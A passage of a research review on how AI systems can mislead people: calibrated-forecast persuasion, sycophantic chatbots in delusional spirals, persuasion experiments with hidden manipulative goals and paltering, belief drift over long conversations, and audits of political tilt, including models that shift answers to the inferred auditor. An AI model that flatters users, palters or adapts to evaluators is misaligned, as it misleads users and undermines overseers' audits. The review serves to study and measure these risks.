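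The theorem originally covered only statistical questions, which ask for an average over the population, such as the share of customers who bought a product. Bassily and colleagues extended it to any quantity that one person's data can change by at most 1/*n*, and to finding the model that best fits the data. Nobody has an equivalent theorem for questions like "should I buy this fund?"

The theorem also requires a trusted answerer, who uses a randomly drawn sample, answers the question the analyst asked and adds the right amount of noise. The danger in this setting comes from the questioner, who may unintentionally ask questions that fit chance features of the sample, whereas in the adviser's case it comes from the answerer. If the adviser could choose which customers went into the sample, or which questions to answer, the theorem would not protect her client. Even with a trusted answerer,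 an analyst can form false beliefs about matters she never asks about.

### Calibrated forecasts

Calibration depends less on the forecaster's honesty, because a listener can check it against events. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she forecasts at a given probability happen with that frequency. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, since one day's weather can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. It also passes closure, so a forecaster who is calibrated in January and in February is calibrated over both months together.

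*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster who knows this announces an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry one. The table compares her forecasts with two alternatives.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Calibrated? |
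|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | Dry | Dry | Dry | Dry | Dry | Rain | Rain | Rain | Rain | |
| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Coarse | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | Yes |
| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |

It rained on three of the five days with a coarse forecast of 60% and on two of the five days with a coarse forecast of 40%, so the coarse forecasts pass. The extreme forecasts fail because one of the days with a forecast of 100% was dry.

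A forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run by forecasting 60% on a set of days when the true chance is 80% on two-thirds of them and 20% on the rest, because these average 60%. Merging days this way produces a mean-preserving contraction, in which the forecasts move closer together but their overall average stays the same. Jain and Perchet prove that a calibrated forecaster can produce any mean-preserving contraction of the truthful forecasts and nothing else, so her forecasts can be vaguer than the truth but not more extreme.

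That is enough to influence decisions. Suppose an umbrella company supplies the forecasts. A customer values staying dry on a rainy day at £10, so he pays £6 to rent an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 60%. With truthful forecasts, he rents on the half of days when the chance is 80% and gains an average of £2 each time. The company can instead announce 60% on all of those days and on half of the days when the true chance is 20%. He then rents on 75% of days, but his average gain is zero, the same as if he had no forecasts and never rented.

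The company can't do better while it stays calibrated. Jain and Perchet prove that an informed forecaster's highest long-run payoff equals what she could achieve by Bayesian persuasion, as the prosecutor did with the judge. Unlike the judge, who had to know how the prosecutor designed his investigation, the customer needs only a record of past forecasts and weather. The theorem assumes that the statistics of the weather don't change over time, that the customer believes forecasts as long as they pass the test, and that failing the test leaves the forecaster worse off.

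Calibration also permits outright lies. In another of their examples, the true chance that a market is in a good state is always either 5% or 95%. A financial platform gains from keeping users engaged, and vague forecasts make users spend longer looking for information. Under suitable assumptions about its income, the best calibrated policy for the platform is to announce only 15% or 85%. It announces 15% on one in nine of the days when the true chance is 95%. Unlike the adviser's statements, which were all true but misleading as a series, some of these forecasts contradict what the platform knows, yet the series passes the calibration test.

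### What a listener gains from calibration

A listener who acts on calibrated forecasts has some protection. Jain and Perchet prove that he has no regret in the long run, meaning that no single fixed action would have served him better on the days with a particular forecast. For example, the customer would have gained nothing by never renting on the days with a forecast of 60%. But regret is measured only against fixed actions, not against what he would have done if he had heard the truth. With truthful forecasts, he would have earned an average of £1 a day.

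This protection disappears if the test is too lenient. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies a forecaster who maximises her own payoff within a fixed limit on calibration error. If the umbrella company may be off by five percentage points on average, it can announce 60% on days when it rains only 55% of the time. The customer then rents on 86% of days and loses about 43p a day on average, so he would do better to ignore the forecasts.

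A listener who learns only from his own results can be even easier to exploit. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, the listener prefers whichever action has worked best so far after a given message. For the first half of the series, the forecaster sends one message when the chance of an event is 20% and another when it is 80%. Then she swaps them. The listener keeps relying on the old record for some time, which raises the forecaster's average payoff from 2 to about 2.5. If the messages were "20%" and "80%", a calibration test would expose the swap, because the event would follow each message about half the time over the whole series.

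Calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. Someone who always announced a 50% chance of rain would be calibrated in the weather example. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge can achieve calibration for any sequence of events by adjusting her forecasts to the record so far.

### Calibration in conversation

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and an AI model that each have information about a patient that the other lacks. They take turns stating a probability until they roughly agree, and then learn the outcome before the next case.

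Their guarantee requires both parties to be conversation-calibrated. In each round, the speaker's forecasts must match the observed frequencies even among only the cases where the other party had just stated a particular probability. For example, when the doctor says 30% and the model replies 60%, the event must happen in 60% of such cases. This condition is weaker than perfect Bayesian reasoning, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient method to make any predictive model satisfy it. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) derives this condition from a related one on the forecaster's regret.

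If both parties meet the condition over enough cases, their forecasts come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is because whenever a calibrated reply differs from the previous forecast by more than ε, it lowers the average squared error by more than ε², and the error can't fall below zero. For agreement within ten percentage points in 90% of cases, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If the parties exchange only recommended treatments, about 100 rounds are enough, by a similar theorem.

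On average, the final forecasts are at least as accurate as the ones either party started with, even after a long conversation. But the doctor has to be calibrated too, and nobody can ensure that a person is. The condition also doesn't require the model to share what it knows, since a sycophantic model that only repeated a calibrated doctor's last forecast would satisfy it.

Competition might give models a reason to share more. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine several medical models, each slightly favouring a different company's drugs. No single model's aims match the doctor's exactly, but an average of their aims does, because the biases cancel out. If the doctor tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best, she does about as well in equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned model. This requires some weighted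 combination of the models' aims to be close to the user's. If every provider profits from keeping users online for longer, no weighting removes that bias.

All these protections depend on learning what happened. The umbrella customer sees the weather. The doctor learns each outcome, and she can compare competing models only if she can tell how well each serves her. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust their reliance on an adviser over repeated conversations. Participants did so only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time persuaded them as effectively as one that had always been right.

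## What do long conversations with AI systems do to people's beliefs?

People who use a chatbot for months often never learn which of its answers were wrong, so protections that rely on feedback do little for them. Logs from heavy users show what is said in such conversations, and experiments can show the effects. But most experiments stop after one conversation, and most that last for weeks measure loneliness or attachment instead of beliefs about the world.

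### Chat logs from harmed users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some responded to a survey advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. The participants' logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so the longer half of the conversations must contain over 90% of the messages.

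The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots did in them. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then applied the codes to each message, using the three previous messages as context. On a test sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time.

Over 70% of chatbot messages showed at least one of six kinds of sycophancy (over 80% according to the paper's introduction). The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, summarised what the user had said in 36.3%, and claimed that other people admired the user in 3.6%. They also claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

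After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues accept that romantic messages may keep people talking, or that people who are already deeply involved may both talk for longer and receive more of them.

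The sample can't show how often chatbots lead to delusions. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, and nobody knows how many users without delusions there were for each of the 19 included. The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots flatter unharmed users in 70% of messages too, the same rate in these logs is no evidence that flattery caused the harm. Even if unharmed users receive much less flattery, the difference may exist because users who became delusional invited more of it.

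The logs cover months of use, but nobody measured what these people believed before they started, so the study doesn't show how much the conversations changed their beliefs. The codes also apply to one message at a time, so they would miss selection like the adviser's.

### One persuasive conversation

Experiments avoid these problems by assigning people to conversations at random and measuring their beliefs before and after. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements. Most then had one conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro before giving their opinion again.

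The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. For others, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A control group had no conversation and read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy studies, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to and in 8.8% when they did not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the finance studies, the version told to use the tactics strengthened more people's existing beliefs but did not reverse significantly more of them. In the health studies, only that version reversed more beliefs than the cards did.

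The number of manipulative tactics in each message is therefore a poor guide to how a conversation changes beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with smaller changes. The cards were one-sided too, so these comparisons measure what a conversation adds to selected information, not the full effect of the conversation or the information. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

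*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI systems moved participants about 13 points further, elite debaters (four of them world champions) 8.3 points, and professional canvassers 6.9 points.

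The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At that rate, a system could make most of the adviser's fifty reports in 15 minutes. When the researchers limited the systems to messages of human length, sent at human speed, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters the researchers had coached.

The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade people. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when they were being given inaccurate claims. The correlation between their sense that the other party had lied and the share of claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05.

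Apparent evidence also matters when an AI system argues against a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument lowered belief by 3.8 points, about 7 points less than a system that could use them.

### Restricting the system to accurate claims

If people respond to claims whether or not they are true, a developer might hope to protect them by making the system stick to the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it in a single conversation. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

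The researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie in one experiment and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in another. They measured belief on a 100-point scale.

| Instruction | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for it | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May lie | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Accurate arguments only | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

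The truth requirement removed about three-fifths of the misleading effect and little of the corrective one. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations, which accounts for part of the reduction in the misleading effect.

When the truth-constrained model did argue for the theory, its effect was roughly 7.7 points, or 64% of its effect when it could lie. This suggests that weaker persuasion accounts for slightly more than half of the fall from 11.9 to 4.6 points, and refusals for the rest. The split is approximate because the model may have been more likely to comply when more true facts supported a theory.

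The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of true statements, since 5.9% of the claims were still false. But belief also rose in the most accurate quarter of conversations, by 11.5 points when the model could lie and by 5.1 when it could not. Costello and colleagues conclude that the truth of individual claims may be only weakly related to the truth of the overall conclusion. They think the model palters, choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The adviser uses the same method, and here it worked on real people within one conversation.

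A second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, lowered belief to slightly below its starting level. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, may be harder to correct, because a fact-checker may find no false claim to rebut.

Models also differ in how readily they mislead people. Another experiment allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions and lowered belief by 14 points.

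### How quickly the effects fade

A single conversation can still have a measurable effect weeks or months later, though most of it fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgement that were still present about two weeks later, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

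Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 rated the same policies. Five to ten months after the conversation, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. They had registered the main experiments in advance, but not the follow-up.

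These follow-ups measure how long the effect of one conversation lasts when the person has no further contact with the persuader. People who talk to a chatbot every day start the next conversation before the effect of the last one has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. Many of their participants had several conversations, but usually on a different issue each time.

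### Trials that last for weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing repeated use with a single conversation. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that included joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in a continuing bond.

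In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, participants' sadness about ending their conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A test of the first session alone would have overestimated the model's lasting appeal and underestimated the attachment it produced.

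Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model also shifted people's beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious, and users came to see the model more as a friend and less as a tool. This is evidence that repeated use can change beliefs about AI itself, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot that argues for the same falsehood every day becomes more persuasive.

Other trials also follow people over time but ask different questions.

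- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial with 1,400 American adults. Those with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, while a control group had none. Participants chose personal topics from a list of 16 prompts, and the researchers tracked outcomes such as whether they came to prefer AI to people for advice. The design varies sycophancy over repeated use, but it doesn't follow one factual belief.
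- *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use rose over four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so other events during those weeks, such as holidays, could explain some of the changes it observed.
- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days with a companion chatbot with 21 days of word games. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect with other people after 7 and 14 days, but not after 21.

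In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) recorded 770 Italian adults who talked to the same model about the same subject once a week for four weeks. The subject was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each ten-turn conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments.

The researchers released the conversations and ratings as a public dataset, which others can use to study how opinions change from week to week. The dataset has three weaknesses for measuring whether changes in opinion accumulate over several conversations. People reported how much their own opinion had changed instead of rating the same claim before and after. Everyone had four conversations, so there is no comparison group that had fewer. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final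 data, so those who found the conversations tiresome or unconvincing may be missing.

### Changes in the system

A model's own behaviour can also change during a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, had them debate another model for ten rounds, then repeated the questions. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5's rate rose to as much as 72.7% when the other model used a persuasion technique such as presenting information.

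Models also changed their answers when no one was trying to persuade them. After reading up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions. GPT-5 changed 13.5% after this kind of reading, but only 1.7% after doing its own research on the web.

The researchers also tested what models did when a task required them to choose between tools or actions that implied different positions. Most changes in stated belief came in the first few rounds, but the models' choices kept changing as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten. An auditor who asked a model for its views early could therefore miss later changes in its behaviour.

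These experiments used 2025 models and had another model play the user, so the rates may differ for current systems and human users. A changed answer is not necessarily worse, particularly on a moral dilemma. Still, the results show that a model's first reply can be a poor guide to its later ones. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots claimed sentience and declared romantic interest more often in longer conversations. They suggest that safeguards may weaken in long conversations, although the users' own behaviour could also explain the pattern.

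This is a problem for any guarantee that a developer bases on opening messages. The composition theorems require every step to meet its limit whatever came before, but a test of first replies covers only conversations with no history. Suppose the test finds that 1% of replies are misleading. The developer would then expect an average of 0.5 misleading replies in a conversation of 50. But if the rate is 1% for the first ten replies and 5% afterwards, the average is 2.1. Adding the rates is still valid, but the 1% rate does not apply to the last 40 replies.

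### How influence might grow

Current data are compatible with very different rates of growth in the effect of repeated conversations. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month on the same subject, and each would move them 13 points on its own. Suppose also that about 40% of each effect remains after a month and 14% after ten months, as in the two political follow-ups. The total effect just after the latest conversation then depends on how the individual effects combine.

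| Assumption | 1 conversation | 12 conversations | 24 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation only restores the original effect | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Effects add up, and each fades by 60% a month | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Effects add up, and 14% of each never fades | 13 | 38 | 60 |

Steady fading by 60% a month doesn't fit the later follow-up, because almost nothing would remain after ten months. But the two follow-ups involved different models and issues, so comparing them can't show which assumption is right. Permanent effects also can't keep adding up at the same rate, because under the last assumption someone who started at 50 would reach the top of the scale by the nineteenth conversation.

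Each conversation may also change how the person responds to the next. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and that a conversation in which GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory raised trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This could make later conversations more persuasive. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than others, which suggests the opposite. Both findings about who is easier to persuade compare different people, so neither shows what repeated use does to one person.

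To measure how effects accumulate across conversations, researchers would have to vary the number of conversations at random and keep the subject the same. They could use an invented fund, as Google DeepMind did, and have a chatbot describe one of two new reports in each conversation. Participants would have 1, 5, 20 or 50 conversations about the fund over ten weeks. On the remaining weekdays, they would talk to the chatbot about something unrelated, so that everyone spent the same amount of time with it. For half the participants, the chatbot would pick a favourable report whenever it could, and for the rest it would pick at random.

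The adviser's example gives predictions to compare with the results. If the fund is poor and a participant starts out 50% confident that it is good, their confidence after an average series should be as follows.

| Conversations | Naive, selective chatbot | Naive, random choice | Informed, selective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| 5 | 64% | 40% | 36% |
| 20 | 91% | 16% | 9% |
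| 50 | 99.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Real people may forget earlier reports, grow suspicious or lose interest, so their beliefs could move much less than these. Comparing the selective and random chatbots would show how much of the change came from selection and how much from repeated contact. Researchers should record the reports the chatbot left out, and ask some participants for their opinion only at the end, in case answering the same question every day influences them. A follow-up several months later would show how much of the effect lasts.

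The study would be large but feasible. The margins of error in Costello and colleagues' first experiment imply that individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Each group would therefore need roughly 1,600 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups, which is about the size of the effect that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. Eight groups would need about 12,500 people. If 89% of participants finished, as in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, researchers would have to recruit about 14,000. At the completion rate in *Talk2AI*, they would have to recruit 43,000.

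Researchers could tell additional groups at the start how the selective chatbot picks its reports. This would show whether people can use this knowledge as the informed client does or keep trusting the reports.

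## Does a guarantee for each user hold for a whole deployment?

Even if researchers learned exactly what fifty conversations do to one person, they would still need to work out what happens across the hundreds of millions of people who talk to a popular system. A limit on the chance of misleading each user also limits the average number misled. But the actual number can be far from that average, and small errors that all point the same way can add up across the population.

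### Counting misled users

Suppose a system misleads each of its *N* users with probability at most *d*. The expected number of misled users is the sum of the individual probabilities, so it is at most

> N × d

If *d* is one in a thousand and there are a billion users, that is a million people. To reduce that to a thousand people, the developer needs a *d* of one in a million.

This bound holds however the errors depend on one another, but that dependence greatly affects how much the number of misled users can vary. If the system misleads each of the billion users independently with probability one in a thousand, the number misled will almost certainly be within 3,000 of a million. If instead everyone asks the same question and gets the same answer, which has one chance in a thousand of being misleading, the system misleads nobody with probability 99.9% and all billion users with probability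 0.1%. The expected number is a million in both cases. If the developer knows nothing about how the errors depend on one another, she can conclude only that the chance of misleading 100 million people or more is at most 1%.

Even an impartial adviser faces this problem. Through bad luck, about one series of reports in 2,000 leaves her client badly wrong about a poor fund. If a firm had a million clients and gave each of them different reports, about 500 would be misled this way. If copies of one system instead gave all million clients the same fifty reports, there would be about a 1 in 2,000 chance that every client was misled.

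The limit also has to hold for each user separately. If it held only on average, a system with a billion users and a limit of one in a thousand could mislead 10% of a particular group of ten million people and nobody else.

Showing that *d* is small enough takes a lot of testing. If 3,000 independent test conversations mislead nobody, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, she needs three million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from smaller tests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour, then work out how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But they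 studied behaviours that a judge can usually recognise in a single reply, such as helping with dangerous chemistry, and a single reply would not reveal the adviser's selection.

### Errors that do not average out

Let a user's error be the distance that the system moves them towards one side of a question, compared with a fair presentation. It is positive for one side and negative for the other. If each error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of *N* errors has variance

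> σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The variance of the total is the sum of *N* variances, each equal to σ², and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing this sum by *N*² gives the formula. As *N* grows, the second term approaches zero but ρ does not change. The table shows the typical size of the average error when each user's error is typically 10 points.

| Users | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
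|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

With a correlation of only 0.05, the errors of a billion users average out no better than those of 20 independent users.

Copies of one model share their biases because they share weights. If training has made the model slightly more fluent on one side of a question, every copy has that slant. Here ρ is the share of the variance that comes from this shared slant, judged before anyone knows which way the model leans. Once the company has released the model, the slant is fixed. Separate conversations may then vary independently, but around the slant instead of around zero.

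Suppose that 30 million people vote in a referendum and ten million of them ask the same system about it. Suppose also that a slight tilt in how the system presents the question makes each of those ten million one percentage point more likely to vote yes. The tilt would add about 100,000 yes votes, enough to raise the yes share from 49.8% to 50.1%. If the system instead changed 100,000 votes in random directions, the gains and losses would nearly cancel out, and the yes total would typically change by about 300.

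### Do different models make different mistakes?

People also get slanted information from newspapers, teachers and friends, but these sources have different slants, which partly cancel out. The errors of competing AI models could also partly cancel out if they were different enough.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessers. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.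 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

When models share errors, those errors can affect the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the underlying theory, in which a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

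Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions with known outcomes and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. With a correlation of 0.78, averaging three models reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. A user who treated three agreeing chatbots as three independent opinions would be overconfident.

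These correlations are partly due to the questions, because nobody could have predicted some of the outcomes. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Some models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

### Finding a tilt too small to notice

A shared slant is easier to detect than one that varies from copy to copy, because every conversation provides evidence of it. Suppose a neutral system would open with the case for yes in half of its conversations about the referendum, while the actual system does so in 51%. A user who asked 50 times would hear the case for yes first 25.5 times on average instead of 25. Chance typically changes that number by 3.5, so the user could not notice the slant.

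An auditor with the logs of *n* independent conversations can estimate the share with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Under a standard test, she reports a tilt if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which wrongly accuses a neutral system 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching a real tilt, she needs it to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors in size. For a tilt of one percentage point, this requires

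> n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.01)² = 140² = 19,600 conversations

A user who asked about the referendum ten times a day would need more than five years to reach the required number of conversations. If the company has a billion users and one in a thousand asks about the referendum on a given day, its logs will contain a million conversations about it from that day alone. The required number grows quickly as the tilt gets smaller.

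| Share that favours one side | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 200 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 50.1% | 1.96 million |

The same calculation applies to the adviser. An auditor who could see the reports she left out needed only about 15 conversations to detect that she always chose the favourable report from a mixed pair. If she instead chose it 51% of the time, the auditor would need 19,600 mixed pairs, which for poor funds means about 41,000 conversations, or the full records of more than 800 clients.

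These figures assume that the conversations are independent. If each user contributes 20 conversations with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the auditor needs 2.9 times as many conversations, or about 57,000. She can avoid this increase by sampling one conversation per user.

### What the logs do not settle

Personalised messages can hide a tilt from an auditor who looks only at the total. If a system favours yes in 60% of its conversations with one half of its users and in 40% with the other half, the overall share is 50%. About 200 conversations from either half would expose the tilt, but the auditor has to know how to divide the users. If she tests a thousand possible groups and corrects for the number of tests, she needs about 600 conversations from each group, or about 60,000 from each to find a tilt of one percentage point instead of ten.

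An outside auditor who can only ask the system questions has a further problem, because the system may adapt to her. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) repeated three standard political tests on six leading models. All six leaned left on all three tests when the prompt didn't describe the person asking. When the prompt said that the person was a conservative Republican, the answers shifted considerably. Such an audit may therefore partly measure the model's inference about who is testing it. An auditor with access to logs can instead read what the system told its actual users.

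Logs contain medical, legal and romantic details, so companies have good reasons not to share them. Totals are easier to publish. In a count of 19,600 conversations, each from a different person, chance variation is about 70. Differential privacy with an ε of 0.1 requires noise of only about 14, which the auditor can offset with 4% more conversations. But a person or a model must first read every conversation and decide which side it favoured.

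If a model reads the conversations, its biases affect the result. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. Reading more conversations does not reduce this error, just as adding users did not reduce the ρ term.

The auditor also needs a standard of neutrality. Giving both sides equal space may be fair for a referendum, but it would mislead people when nearly all the evidence supports one side. With a million conversations, she can detect a departure of 0.14 percentage points from any standard she picks, but the company can still dispute her choice of standard.

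### Measurements of political tilt

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked which party to vote for (Euronews, 2025). Each party had the same number of profiles, so accurate advice would have recommended each party about equally often. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. They hardly ever recommended some of the other parties, even to voters whose views matched those parties' positions perfectly.

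A voter who received one of these recommendations could not know how often the chatbot gave the same one to others. According to International IDEA, the authority described the bias as clear but not deliberate. A rule that prohibits only intentional deception would therefore not cover it. Researchers in Denmark ran a similar test with questions from the 2022 Danish election. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties.

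OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. The estimate came from using a model to check a sample of real traffic for five kinds of bias, including coverage that favours one side. At that rate, up to 100,000 of every billion responses could be biased. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because the total also includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for. OpenAI says the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

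OpenAI's method also judges each response separately. If a system opened with one side 51% of the time, every response could pass as fair.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grader model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful and detailed, which avoids having to decide what a neutral answer would be. Across 1,350 pairs, the scores of six models, all now old, ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 89% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%.

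These scores don't show which side the uneven replies favoured. If 5% of pairs are uneven, their effects on a large population may cancel out if half favour each side, but they accumulate if all favour the same side. Even if the grader recorded a winner for every pair and never made a mistake, 1,350 pairs would be enough to reliably detect a tilt towards one side only if it were about four percentage points or more.

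In practice, the graders sometimes disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both judged, while human raters agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. Their overall scores differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic tested only single replies to single prompts, and notes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

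### A safety case for honesty

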